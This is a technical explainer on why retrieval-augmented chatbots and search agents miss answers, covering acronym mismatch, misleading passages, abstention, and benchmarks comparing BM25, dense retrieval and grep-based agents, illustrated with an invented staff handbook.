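| Abstain if the context is not enough | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about whether it is enough, then decide | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |

Telling the model to abstain works when evidence is missing because the model only has to detect that the answer isn't there. A misleading passage makes the context appear sufficient, so the instruction gives the model no reason to abstain, and longer reasoning helps little. The instruction also made the models decline more questions that the passages did answer, and nearly half of the answers lost this way had been correct.

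The check against memory cuts the errors most, but it would work poorly in a company chatbot. It compares the answer from the passages with the one the model gives without them, and the chatbot abstains if they differ. If the model has no confident answer of its own, the check accepts whatever the passages support, so a wrong answer about a private acronym such as the sales team's "FZ" would pass. On the PTO question, even if the search had found passage A, the model might answer "no" from its memory of the law, and the check would then withhold the handbook's correct "yes".

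A literal search can set a similar trap without anyone editing a passage. Suppose the handbook also contained this:

> Passage E: "Employees on unpaid personal leave do not earn PTO until they return to active work."

E contains both "earn" and "PTO", so BM25 gives it a score of about 8.5 and ranks it well above B. E's statement is true, but it is about a different kind of leave. A model trained on text that describes FMLA leave as usually unpaid could easily use E's statement as the answer.

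An acronym with two meanings can be worse. When the delivery driver asks the insurance question "What does PIP pay for?", the search might return a passage that reads "A PIP pays for up to six coaching sessions." The passage is about performance improvement plans, but it answers the question completely and in the same words, so anyone who judged the context from the retrieved passages alone would probably call it sufficient.

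Setiawan did not test misread acronyms, so the true rate for them could be higher or lower than 41.6%. Passage E is easier to catch than most of the edited passages because it says "personal leave". The models seemed to notice such clues. Under the instruction to abstain, they answered 63% of the misleading questions on Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple searches, but only 20% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine two facts. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name in HotpotQA often breaks the link between those facts, which makes the error easier to spot. The PIP passage has no such clue, and the driver's question is as simple as those in Natural Questions.

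Setiawan checked 200 of the swaps by hand and judged 13% of them broken. One put two Washington hospitals in South Yarra, an Australian suburb. Leaving out the broken swaps raised the error rate slightly, so they did not cause the result.

### When the chatbot denies that something exists

The handbook never uses "FMLA", so a chatbot might also tell the employee that the company does not offer FMLA leave. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) calls this a premise denial. The model treats its failure to find something as evidence that the thing doesn't exist.

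Researchers built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The chatbots could search only the version from 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in that version, and 300 were about features added to the wiki later. One of the 300 was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The retrieved pages listed armour made of leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer, as the researchers wanted. Qwen3 32B denied that copper horse armour existed, gave its protection as zero and offered the figure for gold instead.

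The researchers tested 27 models, some both with and without a "thinking" mode, which made 40 combinations. The table gives the averages.

| Searches | Admitted not knowing (300 unanswerable questions) | Answer accuracy (700 answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to three, at the model's request | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval made the models more likely to say they didn't know, whereas Joren and colleagues found that abstention fell when models received passages, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But those rates cover all questions, including the many that the passages answered, where abstaining less is an improvement. Thakur and colleagues counted abstentions only where no answer was available, and their rule is stricter because a denial counts as a failure.

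Letting the model search again lowered the abstention rate in 30 of the 40 combinations and significantly raised it in none. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B searched once and correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Returning ten passages instead of five also lowered the rate. Adding both query rewriting and reranking lowered it for all 12 models tested this way.

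Query rewriting, reranking and a larger k are also remedies for vocabulary mismatch, so a developer who adds them to find passage A may get a chatbot that guesses more when there is no such passage. The benchmark probably makes these remedies look worse than they would be for the handbook. Its 300 facts were missing from the collection, so no further search could have found them, whereas passage A is there and a search for "family and medical leave" would find it. Repeated search also could not improve accuracy much in the benchmark, because the first hybrid search had already returned the right passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions.

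Neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model admitted not knowing, although larger models answered more questions correctly. The researchers chose their models partly to limit costs, so the strongest commercial systems may behave differently. Training a model to abstain also tended to make it decline questions it could have answered. After such training, one 3-billion-parameter model rose from 35.7% to 89.3% on the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

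### How much rewording costs

In all of these tests, the researchers varied the passages and kept the question the same. Other experiments vary the question, which changes both what the search finds and the text the model reads along with the passages.

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to reword questions from four public sets so that they were less formal, harder to read or more polite. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became a chatty request from someone who was "kinda curious". Separately, they added typing errors, or translated questions into Afrikaans and back. They tested two dense retrievers and nine language models. In relative terms, Recall@5, which here counts passages containing the answer, fell by about 15% on average, and the share of replies containing the right answer fell by 16.5%.

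Cao and colleagues also had the models answer without retrieval, to see how much of the loss came from the search. On PopQA, a set of questions about named things such as people and places, rewording cut the right answers by 22.5% with retrieval and by 10.8% without it. Informal wording made almost no difference without retrieval, so most of the loss it caused with retrieval must have come from the search. The comparison is rough because answering from memory is a different task from answering from a passage. A cleaner test would give the model the reworded question with the passages found for the original one, but they did not report one.

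Rewording mostly pushed the right passages down the list without removing them. Typing errors cut one retriever's recall by 22.2% in the first five results but by only 12.0% in the first hundred. A reranker can therefore recover some of the lower-ranked passages. Reranking raised recall by 16.6% for reworded questions, compared with 7.4% for the originals. It could not recover passage A, because keyword search never lists it. The researchers did not test acronyms or specialist terms, so their figures are a poor guide to the effect of swapping "PTO" for "annual leave".

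In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) studied systems that decide for themselves when to search, mainly using BM25, a keyword search method, over Wikipedia. BM25 treats a misspelt word as a different word. On questions that need several facts, such as who the child of a film's director is, one system's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 50.6% when the questions contained spelling errors. With a dense retriever instead of BM25, its accuracy still fell, from 59.2% to 45.8% with misspellings and to 43.4% when people had reworded the questions.

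In these systems, wording also affects whether a search happens at all. The researchers collected two human-written rewordings of each of 600 questions. In up to 55% of cases on some question sets, at least one of the two changed the model's decision about whether to search. Misspellings also made the larger model more likely to skip a search it needed. A model that skips the search answers from memory, as if the search had found nothing.

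Jang and colleagues traced some wrong answers back through the searches. One question asked which of two films, one of them *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. Given the original wording, the model searched for the film's title with "director birth year" and found useful evidence. Given a person's hurried rewording, it searched for "harvest 3000 years movie director" and found nothing useful. It then tried again with "korean" added, which took it further from the answer.

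Across the whole set, the more the model's searches differed from those for the original question, the more often they missed the right documents (a correlation of 0.35). Missed documents were more weakly correlated with lost accuracy (0.20), as expected, because models sometimes answer correctly without the right document and sometimes answer incorrectly with it. Average loss of recall is therefore a poor predictor of how many answers a chatbot will get wrong.

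Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that combined BM25 with dense retrieval and allowed up to four searches per question. They prompted the model, Llama 3.3 70B, to reply "Not mentioned" if it still could not answer. On most of their question sets, it gave a wrong answer more often than it replied "Not mentioned". They read 50 failures on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, and sorted them by cause.

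| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Misled or guessing after incomplete retrieval | 29 |
| Mistake in reasoning | 8 |
| Answer more or less specific than the expected one | 7 |
| Invented answer | 6 |

Incomplete retrieval was by far the most common cause. If the seven answers at the wrong level of detail do not count as real errors, it accounts for 29 of the remaining 43, about two-thirds. The sample is small, and it is unknown how many of the 29 began with a difference in wording. Some clearly did not. When the model searched for the wife of a producer called David Gest, BM25 matched too much and also returned passages about other Davids. The finding that applies to the handbook is that the model still guessed when it had part of the evidence, despite an explicit instruction to say "Not mentioned".

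### Finding out why an answer was wrong

A developer who sees "No, that time is unpaid" in the chatbot's log can't tell from the reply whether the search or the model was at fault. Three checks can help determine which it was, and each requires only the log and someone who knows the documents.

To find the cause of a wrong answer, a developer can first check whether the model received the passage that answers the question. If it did, the model misread or overlooked it. If it didn't, the developer runs the search again with a much longer list of results. If the passage ranks just below the original cutoff, say 21st, the fix is a larger k or a reranker. If it isn't in the first few hundred results, the likely causes are different wording or a fault in how the software processes the text, such as a stop list that deletes "IT". If the documents don't contain the answer, the chatbot should have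 declined to answer, and changing the search won't help.

**2. Supplying the passage by hand.** The developer replaces the lowest-ranked of the five passages with passage A, keeps the question the same, and has the model answer several times, since replies can vary. If the answers are now right, the missing passage caused the error. If they are still wrong, the developer gives the model passage A alone. If that corrects the answers, passages like B or E misled the model. If it doesn't, this suggests that the model does not connect "annual leave" with "PTO", and a glossary definition in the prompt may help more than a better search.

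Distracting passages don't always reduce accuracy much. When Setiawan replaced two of five supporting passages with irrelevant ones, the share of answered questions with an exact match fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. But the remaining three passages still contained the answer, whereas passage A would be the only one of five that did.

**3. Swapping the acronym and the long form in the question.** If passage A appears when the question says "family and medical leave", the difference in wording caused the miss. Changing one term at a time shows which term matters. The scores below use the same invented handbook, with each question word counted once and stop words removed.

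| Question | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Do I still earn PTO while on FMLA? | 0 | 5.35 |
| Do I still **accrue** PTO while on FMLA? | 5.04 | 5.35 |
| Do I still earn **annual leave** while on FMLA? | 8.0 | 0 |
| Do I still earn PTO while on **family and medical leave**? | 12.1 | 5.35 |

Changing the verb puts A on the list but below B. Either of the other two changes puts A ahead, so a single glossary entry for "FMLA" might be enough for this question. The glossary should work in both directions, because some documents use only the acronym. If an acronym is ambiguous, the developer writes out the meaning the user intended, so "What does PIP pay for?" becomes "What does personal injury protection pay for?"

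The last two checks can be combined to measure the problem over a whole set of questions. The developer asks each question in both forms, first with whatever the search finds and then with the right passage supplied. These invented results are for 50 questions:

| Form of the question | Right answers, ordinary search | Right answers, passage supplied |
|---|---|---|
| As the user typed it, with acronyms | 24 (48%) | 42 (84%) |
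| With long forms | 38 (76%) | 44 (88%) |

With the ordinary search, the acronyms lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points. With the right passage supplied, they lowered it by only 4, which is their effect on reading. The other 24 points were lost in retrieval, so this developer should work on the search first. The six questions that fail even with long forms and the right passage fail for some other reason, such as a mistake in reasoning or an error in the handbook.

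Yes-or-no questions make these figures unreliable, because a guess is right about half the time. The developer can reduce the problem by counting an answer as right only if it also cites the supporting passage. A chatbot that replied "yes" to the handbook question and cited passage B would then be marked wrong.

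## Agents that search more than once

An agent, here, is a language model that can call a search tool several times before it answers. It writes a query, reads the results, and then either answers or writes another query. For example, it can search for "FMLA" and then automatically try "family and medical leave", as a developer might do by hand. Query expansion usually happens once, before the model has read much of the collection, whereas an agent can use words from the documents it finds in its later queries.

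Passage A, which answers "Do I still earn PTO while on FMLA?", says that employees on family and medical leave continue to accrue annual leave. An agent might run these four searches, scored with the same invented word counts as before:

| Query | Passage A (the answer) | Passage B (booking days off) |
|---|---|---|
| earn PTO FMLA | 0 | 5.35 |
| FMLA | 0 | 0 |
| family medical leave | 12.1 | 0 |
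| accrue annual leave | 13.1 | 0 |

Passage A ranks first for the last query. "Accrue" occurs in only five other passages, and even if all five also mentioned "annual leave" once, each would score about 12.0.

The model can get new search words from what it already knows or from what it reads. "FMLA" is an easy case because the search for it returns nothing, which suggests that the handbook uses another name, and a capable model knows what the letters stand for. For this question, the third query would be enough.

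"Annual leave" is harder to guess, because an employer might also call PTO "vacation" or "personal days". Suppose the handbook includes passage D, which defines PTO, annual leave and vacation as the same thing. D mentions "PTO" only once, so an agent that sees the first five results will miss it, while one that pages through all 28 will find it. The agent could then learn the word "accrue" if a search for "annual leave" returns a passage such as "Part-time staff accrue annual leave in proportion to their hours."

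Real agents seem to borrow words this way. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search service. On average, 54% of the words agents added to a query had appeared in their earlier results. This figure overstates how much the agents learned from reading the results, since on-topic words tend to appear there anyway. The logs also leave out the user's question and the model's instructions, which probably supplied some of the other 46%.

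### Pi-Serini

The best-known case for keyword search in a loop is *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, May 2026), which examines whether BM25 is good enough when a strong model does the searching. It uses BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. On average, a question needs 6.1 of those documents as evidence.

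Earlier agents on this benchmark had one search tool, which returned five results. Hsu and colleagues gave their agent, Pi-Serini, three tools:

- **Search** runs BM25, stores a ranking of up to 1,000 documents, and shows excerpts from the first five.
- **Browse** pages through a stored ranking without searching again.
- **Read** opens one document, a section at a time.

Each question has a 300-second limit. After 210 seconds, the software blocks the tools and instructs the model to answer. The table separates the evidence documents that a search returned from those whose text reached the model.

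| Model and search | Right answers | Evidence returned | Evidence shown to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BM25, earlier agent | 58.3% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5, dense, earlier agent | 73.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5, BM25, Pi-Serini | 74.6% | 90.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.5, BM25, Pi-Serini | 83.1% | 94.7% | 73.6% |

With the same model and the same kind of search, accuracy rose by 16.3 points, slightly passing that of the agent with dense retrieval. GPT-5 received almost the same share of the evidence as before, so most of the gain probably came from using the documents better, with help from the reading tool, rather than from finding documents that keyword search had missed. This is an inference, because Hsu and colleagues did not add the changes one at a time with GPT-5. The comparison with dense retrieval is also uneven, because the dense agent lacked the long rankings and the browsing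 and reading tools.

On 100 questions with GPT-5.4, changing BM25's settings from the search software's defaults to k₁ = 25 and b = 1 raised the share of right answers from 64% to 82%. At k₁ = 25, ten mentions of a word in an average-length document count 7.4 times as much as one, compared with 2.0 times at Lucene's default of 1.2. This suits long web pages, where a word that keeps recurring is probably the subject. In the handbook, the change would raise the score of passage B, which says "PTO" twice, from 5.35 to 7.5 and leave passage A at zero. The settings were chosen by trying many combinations on 100 of the benchmark's own questions, which may inflate the result a little.

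Longer rankings helped less than they might have because the agents rarely browsed past the results they were first shown. With GPT-5.4, going from 5 to 1,000 results per search raised the share of evidence returned from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share shown to the model never passed 74.7%. All nine models browsed a stored ranking less than once per question on average, so few of them would have reached passage D.

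### Searching with grep

Some agents use grep instead of a search index. Grep is a command that lists every line in a set of files that contains a given string or pattern. It does not rank the lines by relevance, and a search for "accrued" misses "accruing" unless the agent writes a pattern that covers both.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, call this approach direct corpus interaction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordinary terminal commands for searching, listing and reading files, and it answered 80.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 69.0% when the same model used a dense retriever.

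As with Pi-Serini, the terminal agent's advantage did not come mainly from better retrieval. It answered 176 questions that the dense agent got wrong, and in 142 of those the dense agent had already retrieved at least one key document. In a test on 100 questions with a much smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, the terminal agent found only 28% of the key documents, compared with 57% for the dense agent. It still answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 45%, because it could search inside a document once it had found one.

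An agent can get around vocabulary mismatch by listing file names, which a ranked search does not offer. In one published example, the question described a football match by its score, its single yellow card and a later remark by the goalscorer. The agent guessed it might be a World Cup match, listed the files in a folder from the sports site ESPN, and noticed one about England's 1–0 win over Belgium in 1990. An agent could do the same with a staff handbook by listing its section headings and opening "Family and medical leave".

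In another example, the agent was asked for the name of Don Quixote's horse and began by searching for "Rocinante", which is the answer. The model already had the word it needed in memory, and any search works well in that case.

Grep works poorly on large collections. When the researchers doubled the BrowseComp-Plus collection to about 200,000 documents, accuracy on a 100-question sample dropped by 13.6 points and the agent made more than twice as many tool calls. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent reached its tool-call limit on 20 of the 100 questions. A large company's emails and chat messages could reach that size, though a staff handbook would be far smaller.

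*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with dense retrieval on 116 questions about long chat histories, such as what a user had said about their preferences. The researchers tested five models in four agent programs: their own, Chronos, and the command-line tools of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When search results went straight into the conversation, grep scored higher in all ten combinations of model and program. Its lead ranged from 1.7 points (76.7% against 75.0%) to 23.3 points (86.2% against 62.9%).

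When the software saved the results to a file that the model had to open, dense retrieval did better than grep in five of the ten. Grep's score fell most with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, from 93.1% to 55.2%. In a second experiment with fewer irrelevant conversations, dense retrieval was often ahead in Chronos, and it led at every size with Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's tool.

These results are less reliable than the clean sweep suggests. Both experiments include the full histories with results delivered directly, so their scores for that condition should be close. But Claude Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 76.7% in one and 94.0% in the other. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's tool, grep led by 6.9 points in the first experiment and trailed by 11.2 in the second. Sen and colleagues do not explain these differences, so a ten-point gap between search methods may mean little. Chronos also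 gave the model 15 dense retrieval results before its first search, so even its grep-only agents started with some of the right vocabulary.

The researchers acknowledge that the questions also suit literal search, because many answers are exact dates, counts or phrases from the chat. They add that grep handles vocabulary mismatch badly, since an agent that never guesses a distinctive string gets nothing back.

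### Does the loop help with short passages?

BrowseComp-Plus documents average 5,179 words. A document that long may well contain some of the query's words even if the sentence with the answer contains none. Chatbots usually search much shorter passages, so the successes above are weak evidence that an agent would find passage A, which is 15 words long.

The BRIGHT benchmark is a better test, because its questions share few words with their answers and the passages in four of its science sets average only 25 to 52 words. In the results that Li and colleagues report, a single BM25 search has an average nDCG@10 of about 0.19 on those sets. An, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Let Agents Design How They Search*, let GPT-5.4 nano search repeatedly on about half of the same questions, with these results:

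| Search method in the loop | BRIGHT, nDCG@10 | BrowseComp-Plus, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.390 | 47.5% |
| Dense retrieval | 0.450 | 62.6% |
| Terminal commands | 0.457 | 71.6% |

Repeated BM25 searches roughly doubled the score of a single search, so searching repeatedly seems to overcome a good deal of mismatch in short passages. Some of the gain must come from the model reading the results and reordering them. The questions are also about public science, where a model knows the technical terms for things described in plain words.

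BM25 still came last on both benchmarks, which seems at odds with Pi-Serini's results. The likely reasons are that An and colleagues used a small model and showed it five snippets per search. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the choice of model matters. It compared hybrid search with keyword search that accepts AND, OR and NOT, using a large collection of Wikipedia text. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the keyword agent trailed by about three points. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the strongest model tested, the two were level at 71.7% and 71.6%. Keyword search seems to need a model that can think of alternative words, while dense retrieval partly compensates for a weaker model.

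### When rewording does not help

In *ScholarCatalyst* (October 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues published a test on which agents did poorly. They asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced, or could have advanced, 207 of their finished computer science projects. A system gets a question as it stood at the start of a project and has to find those papers among 191,000. The test has 207 broad questions, each about a whole project, and 687 narrower ones, each about one part of a project. The table gives recall@20.

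| System | Broad questions | Narrower questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Embedding 2, one search | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 agent using the same embeddings | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| o3 agent using the same embeddings | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 agent using grep | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 agent using grep | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The agents that searched many times did no better than the single dense search they were built on. That search's first 100 results contained 70% of the relevant papers, and the agents' final lists included almost none of the other 30%. About half of the relevant papers did not come up in any search during an agent's run. The first search, which used the question as written, supplied about two-thirds of those that did, and later searches added few.

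Sometimes the later searches led away from the answer. One question asked how AI agents could make better use of past experience. The dense search returned three of the four relevant papers in its first 30 results, but none in the first ten, which were all the GPT-4.1 agent saw. The agent then searched for general phrases such as "transfer learning in reinforcement learning agents with memory" and never saw any of the four papers.

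This is a harder problem than vocabulary mismatch. The papers that researchers credited were no closer to the question, in words or in meaning, than related papers they had rejected. A useful paper might concern a different subject altogether, so the model often could not find it by trying another name for the same thing, as it could by searching for "annual leave" instead of "PTO". Still, the test shows that when a model cannot guess what the right document would say, searching again mostly returns documents similar to those it already found.

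In the last row of the table, Claude Fable 5.1, a much newer model, used grep about as well as it used dense retrieval. It may have read the finished papers in training, and the researchers include it only for comparison. But they also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on projects published before and after its training data ended. On the broad questions, the agent using it beat dense search by about the same margin in both groups, so memory is probably not the whole explanation. On the narrower questions, no agent in that test beat dense search.

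### Going round in circles and stopping too soon

As an agent keeps searching, it finds fewer new documents. *ITER* (2026) reports on 26,482 recorded agent runs with ten results per search. On average, the second search returned 7.6 documents that the agent had not yet seen, the third returned 6.6, and searches from the eighth onwards returned 3.9 each. According to *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), agents tend to alternate between heavily rewriting a query and repeating an old one, and they add words to a query only in the early rounds.

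Keyword search has an advantage when an agent searches more than once, because replacing a word changes which passages match, while a reworded question often has nearly the same embedding as the original. Zeng and colleagues found that successive searches for the same fact overlapped less with their keyword agent than with their hybrid agent, and that the keyword agent recovered from failed searches more often.

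Agents can also commit too early to a wrong idea. Hsu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 69.8% in the same system. Both models sometimes searched for a guess that was not in the question. When the guess failed, GPT-5.5 tended to go back to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about it. The researchers call this premature branch commitment.

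The agent could stop even sooner on the handbook question if the handbook contains passage E, the rule about unpaid personal leave. The first search will then rank E at the top, and the agent may never search for "family medical leave", which would have found A. The agent could also stop too early when the driver asks "What does PIP pay for?" and the search returns a passage about coaching sessions.

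An agent whose first results are no good has to decide when to give up. In Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test, repeated searching made models less likely to admit that they didn't know. Zeng and colleagues removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three sets, and found that the keyword agent declined to answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the hybrid agent. They attribute the difference to failed keyword searches being easier to recognise, since a dense search always returns something related.

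An empty result can mislead an agent too. A search that requires both "PTO" and "FMLA" finds nothing in the handbook, although passage A has the answer. An agent that took the empty result as proof would tell the employee that the handbook doesn't cover the subject.

### Company documents and private acronyms

An agent can connect a private acronym to its meaning only if a document it can search explains the acronym. Suppose a new employee asks how to record a sales opportunity, but the instructions say only "Create an FZ." If an onboarding page says that an FZ, or Formal Zone, is the record of a new sales opportunity, the first search finds that page and a second search for "create FZ" finds the instructions. Without such a page, rewording the query as "log a lead" or "register a deal" won't find them.

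No study from 2026 appears to have measured this on a real organisation's internal documents. The closest tests use invented companies. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) had language models generate about 500,000 emails, chat messages, tickets and other documents for a fictional technology firm, including project codenames and internal acronyms. Of the benchmark's 500 questions, 125 are designed to share few words with the document that answers them.

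They also compared their collection with some of the real documents from Onyx, the company where most of them work. In both, the average embedding similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83, compared with 0.69 in BrowseComp-Plus. Company documents resemble one another more than web pages do, so an agent searching them will probably find more passages that look relevant but aren't.

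*Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on another generated company. Its questions depend on things that employees would know but the obvious record leaves out, such as a promise made on a call. The best of six models answered correctly in 18 of 24 runs, and four were correct in at most 6. When a person had stated the rule on a call, every agent found it at least some of the time. On two questions where only dates and small marks in the data pointed to the right record, the agents gave one correct answer in 72 runs. This fits the "FZ" example, since the agents could use a stated link but rarely worked out an unstated one.

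Developers of company chatbots already expect agents to handle acronyms. The instructions in *AgenticRAG* (2026), a system for company knowledge bases, direct the model to search when a user mentions a company term or an acronym. However, its developers evaluated it on a version of BRIGHT that consists of whole public web pages, which contain few terms private to one organisation.

A glossary could help an agent connect different terms for the same thing, as it does for a single search. *Era by Eon* proposes something similar as its next step, a written store of the facts that employees know. An agent could consult it before its first search and again whenever the results contain an unfamiliar term.
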